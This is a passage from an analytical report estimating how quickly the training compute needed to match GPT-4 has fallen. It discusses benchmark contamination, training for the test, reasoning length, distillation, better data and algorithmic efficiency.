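The lower end, 3× a year, comes from Llama 4 Maverick, which has a GPT-4-level score and used a tenth of GPT-4's compute two years later. This estimate does not depend on Phi-4 or on models without index scores. The upper end comes from the two lines that start near GPT-4, which give 8.6× and 10× a year. At 10× a year, matching GPT-4 by August 2025 should have taken about 8×10^22 FLOP, a seventh of what gpt-oss-20b used. Only very small models used so little compute, and the evidence that any of them matches GPT-4 is weak. At 5× a year, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 4×10^23 FLOP, close to the 5.5×10^23 that gpt-oss-20b used.

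The faster estimates of 16× to 60× are mostly for scores higher than GPT-4's and periods of a year or less, and they often start from a model that used far more compute than it needed. They could still be right for those scores. The compute needed to match a 2025 reasoning model may fall faster than it did for GPT-4, because the techniques were newer and there was more waste to remove.

For factual recall, even 3× a year is probably too fast. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the efficient models at recalling facts, gives a rate of only 1.9× a year, and it may still fall short of GPT-4.

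## Checking whether equal scores mean equal ability

A small model can match GPT-4's score on a test without matching its overall ability. Its developer may have trained it for the kind of question on the test, its training data may have included the test questions, or it may write far longer answers than GPT-4 did. All of these make the fall in training compute look larger than it is. On broad measures of ability, the available figures suggest that training for the test accounts for about a factor of two in compute and longer answers for about a factor of three, both with wide margins of error. The distortion can be much larger on single tests.

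### Training for the kind of question on the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as using any knowledge of how a model will be evaluated when training it. The practice is legitimate and common. Alibaba put instruction data into the pre-training of its Qwen models, and Stability AI rewrote some of its pre-training text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. Such training gives the model practice in the format and the kind of reasoning that the test rewards, even if it never sees a question from the test.

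To find out how much this practice is worth, the researchers tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because developers began to describe such practices in their reports at about that time. They then fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the model's accuracy, C is its pre-training compute and r is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold c, extra compute makes no difference to the score, and above it accuracy climbs with slope α. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

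Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal, often from scores no better than random guessing, while the newer ones improved little. Afterwards the newer models no longer led. They were half a point behind on MMLU, and the difference was not statistically significant on either test.

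The fine-tuning was cheap. Three passes through the mathematics problems, about 200 million tokens, would take Llama 2 70B

6 × 70 billion × 600 million ≈ 2.5×10^20 FLOP

or 0.03% of the compute that Meta used to pre-train it.

Two further experiments make leaked questions an unlikely explanation for the result. ARC and HellaSwag are older tests that usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no lead when scored that way. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D and asked for a letter, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Conversely, the lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models led because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more.

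### What this implies for the catch-up rate

A lead in points can be converted into a saving in compute. If ten times the compute added 20 points to a score (a round number for illustration), a 7-point lead would be worth a factor of 10^(7/20), or 2.2, and a 19-point lead almost a factor of nine. It would be wrong to attribute that whole saving to better training, because the older model's owner could have gained the same points by adding a tiny fraction of its original compute. The older model's score therefore understated what its training run had achieved.

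Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score reached at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023. Giving every model the same fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves sixfold. This suggests that most of the apparent gain in efficiency among these models came from preparation for the tests, but dividing a yearly rate by six would be wrong because the area combines points with compute. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which is nine months older and took similar compute, so the compute needed barely fell between those two models.

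This result may not apply directly to GPT-4. Much of the effect came from models that could not handle the format, but GPT-4 clearly can, since it scores 86.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 had also seen some of GSM8K's practice problems in pre-training, so it was partly prepared for that test. No model in the sample comes close to GPT-4's scores, and the newest dates from June 2024, before any of the models that matched GPT-4 with less compute. Explaining Phi-4's 18-point lead over Llama 2 70B on Epoch AI's index would also take a lot of exam practice.

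The finding does extend beyond base models and beyond two tests. In 36 instruction-tuned and chat models the newer ones again led, by less, and again lost the lead after equal fine-tuning. On five harder benchmarks the results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| GPQA | Gone |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | Gone |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | Down 40%, no longer significant |
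| MATH, hardest problems | Down 33%, still significant |
| MMLU-Pro | Down 19%, still significant |

The practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten, which may be why the fine-tuning helped less on MMLU-Pro. Cutting the MMLU-Pro questions to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was not significant. The remaining leads could be real progress or preparation that the fine-tuning did not match.

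A model's country of origin affected its scores about as much as its date did. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same fine-tuning removed this lead too. Several of the models nearest the efficiency record are Chinese, so their high scores may not mean that their developers have better methods.

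### Scores on the benchmarks that developers report

If developers train for the tests they advertise, their models should do better on those tests than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this with their capability scale. They counted a benchmark as optimised if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so that the optimised and other benchmarks were about equally hard. They then estimated every model's capability once from nine optimised benchmarks and once from ten others.

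Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimised benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The researchers also split the benchmarks at random many times. Between 10% and 37% of these splits gave a difference at least as large, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, so the result is not statistically significant.

By their own estimate of how capability grows with compute (k = 0.168), a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of exp(0.12/0.168), or about two, in training compute. If Phi-4 had all of this advantage and GPT-4 had none, the compute needed would have fallen about elevenfold between them instead of 23-fold, and the yearly rate would be about 4× instead of 5.9×.

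This is only partly reassuring about the indexes. The 2024 cut-off excludes MMLU and GSM8K, where the large leads appeared. General training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics raises scores on advertised and ignored benchmarks alike, so comparing the two groups cannot detect it. The figure is also an average over many models, and the developer of one small model may have optimized for the advertised benchmarks much more than average.

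Zhang and colleagues estimated the limits on attainable scores for six benchmarks, which provides a different kind of check. If preparation for tests were raising every score, all six limits should have risen, but only the one for mathematics clearly did, while those for GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR stayed stable.

At 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, the estimated upper limit on accuracy for the hardest MATH problems is 54%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 21% in Epoch AI's tests, which used a different setup. Models trained with little compute can therefore beat GPT-4 easily in mathematics. Post-training also matters most in mathematics, since base models score far below the limit there but close to it on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

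The contrast is starker at a fixed number of parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the researchers' data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases came from compute, because developers trained the later small models on many more tokens. Even so, a developer could more easily show that a small model had caught up with a large one by testing them on mathematics.

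### Leaked test questions

MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval have been on the public internet since 2020 or 2021, and developers train on text from the internet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a simple way to detect whether a model has memorised them. The researchers gave four open base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after answering it. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One copied a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt.

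| Share of test questions recited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

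These corrected scores show how exposed a model was to leaked questions, but they exaggerate how much it gained, since it might have solved many of them anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%. Only a fifth of the questions had not leaked, so 17% means that ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The experiment cannot show whether the leak added only a few points or ERNIE had also memorised questions that it didn't recite word for word.

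Changing the questions gives a better idea of how much earlier exposure to them inflates scores. The same researchers ran two newer models on 89 programming tasks and then on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of each drop may reflect harder tasks. But on 9 of 63 tasks from another programming benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output appeared to include grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor.

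A test using newer mathematics problems gave a milder result. Zhang and colleagues used each model's score on MATH-500, an older set of problems, to predict its score on AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students held in February 2025. If the AIME questions had leaked into later training data, models released after the competition should score higher than predicted. Among the 90 models tested, the later ones did score slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and a modest leak remains possible.

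How much a leak helps depends on the model and the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small models trained on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. The paper also found that long solutions are far harder to memorise than short ones. That makes a multiple-choice test like MMLU, where the answer is a few tokens, more vulnerable than one that requires written solutions.

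On this evidence, a given leak might have helped GPT-4 more than Phi-4, which is much smaller and had about 15 times as many training tokens for each active parameter. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had only 344 million parameters. Still, leaks can inflate GPT-4's score as well as the scores of the models compared with it, and a leak into GPT-4's training data would make catch-up look slower than it was.

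Later models have had more time to absorb leaked questions, though, and deleting exact copies from the training data does not solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic text can all remain. Phi-4 learned mostly from synthetic text, so anything its teacher models had memorised could have reached it in a form that a search for exact matches would miss. The recitation tests did not include Phi-4 or any other model near the efficiency record for GPT-4's level.

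### Longer answers

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the gains from a reasoning model's extra training and longer answers. They fitted a curve relating compute to scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

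The gain can also be roughly divided between training and longer answers, because one of the Claude models can answer with or without extended reasoning. Each contributed a factor of roughly three. This split overstates training's contribution, because even with extended reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Turning it on multiplied the length by another 10 to 20.

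The benefit of reasoning varies by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics gained a lot, partly because a computer can check the answers during training.

Scher and the reader who criticised the MIRI analysis disagreed about whether to count this as a saving. Scher first responded that algorithmic progress consists of new techniques, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The reader replied that the measurement is meant to track what people pay for a given ability. Training compute used to be a good stand-in for that cost, but a reasoning model moves part of it to every use.

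Scher accepted that the two kinds of compute might be trading off, but thought the amounts were too small to matter for catastrophic risk. In one experiment, language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, and at such prices a malicious user cares only whether the model can do the job. The reader answered that tasks this cheap are far from catastrophic. For the hardest tasks that people now consider worth paying a model to do, the running costs are large enough to matter.

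Scher's side of the argument is the relevant one for a law that limits training compute, because such a law doesn't limit inference. But a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to use them for both training and inference.

However, the small models that match GPT-4 may not use more inference compute than it does. The number of operations needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to a model's active parameters, so if the leaks are right, GPT-4 uses about 85 times as many operations per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning models write answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. Even if Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote an answer 20 times as long as GPT-4's, it would use less than a quarter as many operations, not counting the extra work that very long texts require.

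*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses a hypothesis that halving a model's inference compute requires doubling its training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a quarter of GPT-4's inference compute, so by that rule it should have needed four times GPT-4's training compute. It used a thirtieth, so its saving cannot come simply from exchanging training compute for inference compute.

Answer length still affects which model holds the record. Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick are not reasoning models, so none of their savings in training compute come from extended reasoning, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. If its longer answers raise its scores as much as tripling its training compute would, then its 5.5×10^23 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.7×10^24 at ordinary answer lengths, nearly twice what Phi-4 used. Phi-4 would then hold the record, and the fall in compute since GPT-4 would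 be 23-fold rather than 38-fold.

### How to make a fair comparison

A tester who wanted to know whether a small model really equals GPT-4 could proceed as follows.

1. Write new questions. They should resemble the old test in subject and difficulty, and both models should take the old and the new version. If both do equally worse on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder. If only the small model does worse, its old score probably owed something to leaks or to practice on that test. About 1,000 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 5 points. Recent text alone is no guarantee, because new material often repeats old material, a limitation that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) acknowledges. It describes a complementary test for base models, which measures how well they predict newly published text and so gives no reward for skill at multiple choice.

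2. Give both models the same preparation. Ideally this means fine-tuning both on the same practice questions, but GPT-4's weights are private, so an outsider would need OpenAI's help. Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight and slightly better than GPT-4, is a reasonable substitute. For knowledge questions, a cheaper option is to stop listing the answers and see which one the model finds most probable.

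3. Control the length of the answers. The tester should set the same token limit for both models and repeat the test at several limits. A second comparison at an equal number of operations would let the smaller model write more, which is fair if the question is what a given set of chips can do. Open-ended problems should be scored separately from multiple-choice ones. In *Scale or Reason?*, long reasoning came close to paying for itself on open-ended problems but was an inefficient use of inference compute on most multiple-choice tests.

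4. Test factual recall separately, with no search tool and short answers. An average over many subjects can hide a large deficit here, because a small model makes it up in mathematics. The tester should report wrong answers and refusals as separate figures, because a model that says it doesn't know is more useful than one that invents a date.

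## Where the savings came from

Most of the compute savings since GPT-4 seem to have come from better training data, much of it generated by stronger models. New algorithms contributed less, and the two largest algorithmic advances of the past decade came before GPT-4.

Phi-4 is the clearest case of savings that model design could do little to explain. It matched GPT-4 with about a twenty-third of the compute. It is a dense model, so Microsoft did without mixture-of-experts, one of the main algorithmic savings, which GPT-4 already used if the leaks are right. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" describes only minimal changes to phi-3's architecture and attributes Phi-4's strength to its data, the order in which the model saw that data, and new post-training methods.

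### Better data

Training takes about the same number of operations for every token, however useful the token is, so developers can save compute by filtering out poor text. They can also change the mix of subjects, for example by adding mathematics and code, or add synthetic text. Clear worked solutions to hard problems are rare on the web, but a good model can write millions of them.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better training data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but is vastly better. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 with the kind of text Llama 2 learned from would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that text were unlimited. Developers also now spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which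 supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from the big AI developers. Doctors, scientists and other experts produce much of this data by writing questions and worked answers.

Some of the saving from better data comes from training models for the tests. Millidge compares the newer models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 could probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests that.

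Millidge described the evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute. Researchers ran a similar experiment in 2026 and reported it in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings). The 2019 pair was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and GPT-2's recipe. The 2025 pair was UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered dataset, and OLMo 2's recipe. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

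| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The two savings overlap, since changing both gave about 15× and not 12.0 × 3.7, or 44×.

Phi-4 took about 90,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the balance may differ at that scale. Many changes to model design are meant to keep large runs stable, so they hardly help in small ones. Filtering may matter less for a large model, which has spare capacity for mediocre text. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that the developer has to train on it dozens of times.

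Most of the datasets were selected from the same public web scrape, so the experiment did not cover synthetic text or answers from paid experts. It also left out post-training. These omissions probably explain much of the difference between 1.57× a year and the roughly 5× a year for GPT-4-level models.

In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho considered synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's argument. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained in those ways still found very fast progress, so Ho was not convinced that better data accounts for all of the progress.

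### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 90% after "the capital of France is" and divide the rest among other plausible words, so the student also learns how likely each alternative was. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones. People now also use the word for training on text the teacher wrote, which any customer of a closed model can collect.

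DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a better guide to recent practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes how DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. In a preliminary version of R1, this raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then used R1 to train much smaller students, most of them built on Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists their scores:

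| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's probabilities. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), however, the students' documentation describes ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens. One pass through them takes the 32B student

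6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7×10^20 FLOP

or about 0.02% of the compute that Alibaba used to pre-train the Qwen2.5 model underneath. DeepSeek also tried applying reinforcement learning directly to the same 32B base model. The result scored only 47.0% on AIME, compared with the student's 72.6%, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1.

The saving varies by subject. Epoch AI found that the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for the same MATH score. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, which must have helped their MATH scores. A single test can also be misleading. The smallest student, a 1.5B model, scored 33.8% on GPQA, about level with GPT-4's 33%. Pre-training a model of that size on Qwen2.5's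 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-4's compute, but a model that small almost certainly isn't as good as GPT-4 overall.

Evidence from broader sets of benchmarks suggests a saving of several times:

- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
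- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. Epoch would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

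Several of the models nearest the record for matching GPT-4 with the least training compute relied partly on distillation. Phi-4's teacher was GPT-4o. The earlier Phi models had largely copied GPT-4's abilities, but Phi-4 scores higher than its teacher on science and mathematics questions, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. A student can surpass its teacher if, for example, the developer keeps only the teacher's answers that pass a check. Meta trained some models in the Llama 4 family, which includes Maverick, using *codistillation*, in which the student learns alongside a much larger model that is still in training. Google has also distilled models in its Gemma family (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025).

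These developers mostly used their own models or a partner's. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each had about 10,000 tokens, as the analyst Nathan Lambert suggests, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the R1 students. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. The accusation matters more for competition at the frontier than for the compute needed to match GPT-4, because Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba, not the accused developers, made the models that matched it with the least compute.

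Other evidence of copying is weaker. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this.

People disagree about whether distillation can keep lowering the compute requirement. In the comments on Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), one reader argued that it gives a single jump when developers first adopt it, after which students improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that improving teachers are enough to keep lowering the requirement. If Claude Opus 4.5 makes a better 50-billion-parameter student than an older Claude model would, then an even smaller student of Opus 4.5 can match the older model's student, and the size needed for a fixed score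 falls with each new teacher. Byrnes seems right as long as teachers keep improving, so gains from distillation may slow during a pause. A small student can also absorb only so much from its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that making the teacher stronger eventually makes the student worse.

### Counting the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for adding the teacher's compute to the student's, which in simplified form is

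total compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and N_T are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher learned from. The first term is the student's training. The second is the work the teacher does to produce probabilities for the student's tokens, and the third is the teacher's own training. An analyst can drop the second term if the developer stores the probabilities and uses them for many students, and the third if the teacher already exists.

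Suppose a student model takes 10^24 FLOP to train, close to the figure for Phi-4, and its teacher took 4×10^25, close to a speculative Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI's o1. That estimate assumes that GPT-4o was the base model and that post-training added little compute.

| Accounting method | Total (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 1.0×10^24 | 21 times less |
| Student plus the whole teacher | 4.1×10^25 | About twice as much |
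| Student plus a tenth of the teacher | 5.0×10^24 | 4 times less |
| Student plus a fortieth of the teacher | 2.0×10^24 | 10 times less |

The yearly rate depends heavily on how much of the teacher model's compute is counted. If none is counted, training compute fell 21-fold over the 21 months between GPT-4 and Phi-4, or 5.7× a year. Dividing the teacher's compute among 40 students lowers the rate to 3.8× a year, and assigning all of it to one student leaves no fall.

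The compute a teacher model uses to produce training data can be smaller or larger than the student's training compute. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters uses 2 × 200 billion × 500 billion, or 2×10^23 FLOP, to write 500 billion tokens, which is a fifth of the student's compute. The same teacher would use 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the student's compute, to produce probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens of a long pre-training run.

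Predictions of when a newcomer with access to a suitable teacher model can reach GPT-4's level should count only the student model's training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, Phi-4's teacher, to sell access to it, and would have done so even if Phi-4 had never existed.

For a developer without such access, training a teacher just to produce one student is a poor use of compute. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a law that predicts the student's loss. When they included the compute used to train the teacher, a single student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained without distillation on the same total compute. Distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and even then ordinary training always caught up once the student's compute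 was large enough.

The experiments measured how well models predict web text, and the student models learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The results may not hold for a student that learns from carefully chosen solutions to mathematics problems. But they suggest that a large part of the saving from distillation is compute that somebody else has already used.

### Better algorithms

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual inventions save. They swapped single components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) for alternatives and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss.

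| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| AdamW, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) | 1.87× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside the network's units | 1.17× |
| Better schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

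Multiplying the savings from individual improvements overstates the total. When the researchers undid four of the improvements together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 expected from multiplying their separate effects. The older components evidently worked better with one another than in a modern network.

A mixture-of-experts design lets a model store more knowledge for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' experiments that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about two or less. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b both benefit from this design, but so did GPT-4, if the leaks are right.

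Improvements to *attention*, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, mostly save memory or time. In the original design, the model keeps a large record of every earlier token, which makes long texts impractical. A 2019 method shrank this record but made the model worse, and later methods, including one from DeepSeek, recovered most of the lost quality. FlashAttention performs the same operations as standard attention but moves less data inside the chip. It sped up some training setups threefold without changing their training compute.

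Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that new algorithms of this kind have saved less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. The estimate includes 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2× for smaller changes they did not study. Byrnes counts long-context methods, data and post-training separately, so the estimate does not imply that overall progress was slow.

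Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7× a year over seven years, which is close to the 1.57× in the experiment with old and new datasets. The split is a guess that fits the total, so the agreement only weakly supports the experiment's result.

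Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work to keep larger groups of chips busy, which an outsider would already have counted as growth in compute. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

Some readers thought Byrnes's estimate too low. One listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, an optimiser that may roughly halve the compute needed by itself. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023, so these methods are outside its scope. Another reader objected to separating data from algorithms, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data and reinforcement learning makes new kinds of data useful. This is a good objection, because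 Phi-4's synthetic text came from a carefully designed process, and whether to call that process data or an algorithm is partly a matter of taste.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that most inventions saved little compute, yet the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two inventions that save more compute as training runs grow seem to explain most of the difference.

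The larger of these was the transformer. It replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of small sizes. With about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and with 3×10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Thirty times the compute had multiplied its advantage by about four. Getting from there to 10^23 FLOP takes about 4.4 more thirtyfold increases, so if the pattern holds, the advantage at that scale is roughly

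26 × 4.1^4.4 ≈ 13,000

The other invention was a better balance between model size and training data. Under the scaling laws published in 2020, extra compute should go mostly to larger models, whereas under the Chinchilla laws of 2022, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Following the newer laws saves little compute in a small run but reduces the compute needed by nearly 10× at 2×10^23 FLOP.

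Gundlach and colleagues used full curves instead of two points, added the smaller inventions, and estimated a total gain of 6,930× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23× a year. The two larger inventions account for 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The yearly rate of improvement depends on the architecture used as the baseline. The compute of frontier runs was growing about fourfold a year, so each new transformer beat a hypothetical LSTM of the same size by a wider margin, even if nobody had invented anything new. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at 2×.

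The main objection to these figures is that they rest on a long extrapolation, which leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction. Epoch AI points out that the transformer experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so applying them at 10^23 FLOP extends the curves by five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so their curves must be extended even further. Small errors grow quickly over that range. If each thirtyfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by three instead of four, the result at 10^23 FLOP would be about 3,300×.

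Even if the figures are right, they explain little of the decline since March 2023. GPT-4 was already a transformer, and according to leaked details it was trained on 46 tokens per active parameter, more than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, so OpenAI already had both advantages. Inventions that mostly help large training runs are also less useful to a developer trying to match GPT-4 with a small one. Better data is an explanation that fits the recent evidence more closely. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little, and gains from scale cannot explain that improvement.

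### Smaller models that take more training

*Overtraining* means training a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute. It raises training compute but makes the model cheaper to run, and Erdil dates the shift towards it to 2023. The switch to the Chinchilla laws also made models smaller, but it saved training compute. Developers then went far beyond the ratio of data to parameters that the laws recommend. Some frontier models have up to 100 times that ratio, according to *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

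The cost follows from the usual formula for the loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. A smaller model has a larger second term, so the developer must add enough tokens to shrink the third by the same amount. If both exponents are 0.3 (a round number for illustration), the same loss requires:

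| Model size | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Best size for the compute | 1× | 1× |
| Half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| A quarter | 11× | 2.8× |

Halving the model's size is worth the extra training compute for a company with many users, because each answer then costs half as much. Shrinking the model further soon requires much more training compute, and a model a tenth of the compute-optimal size probably couldn't reach the same loss with any amount of data.

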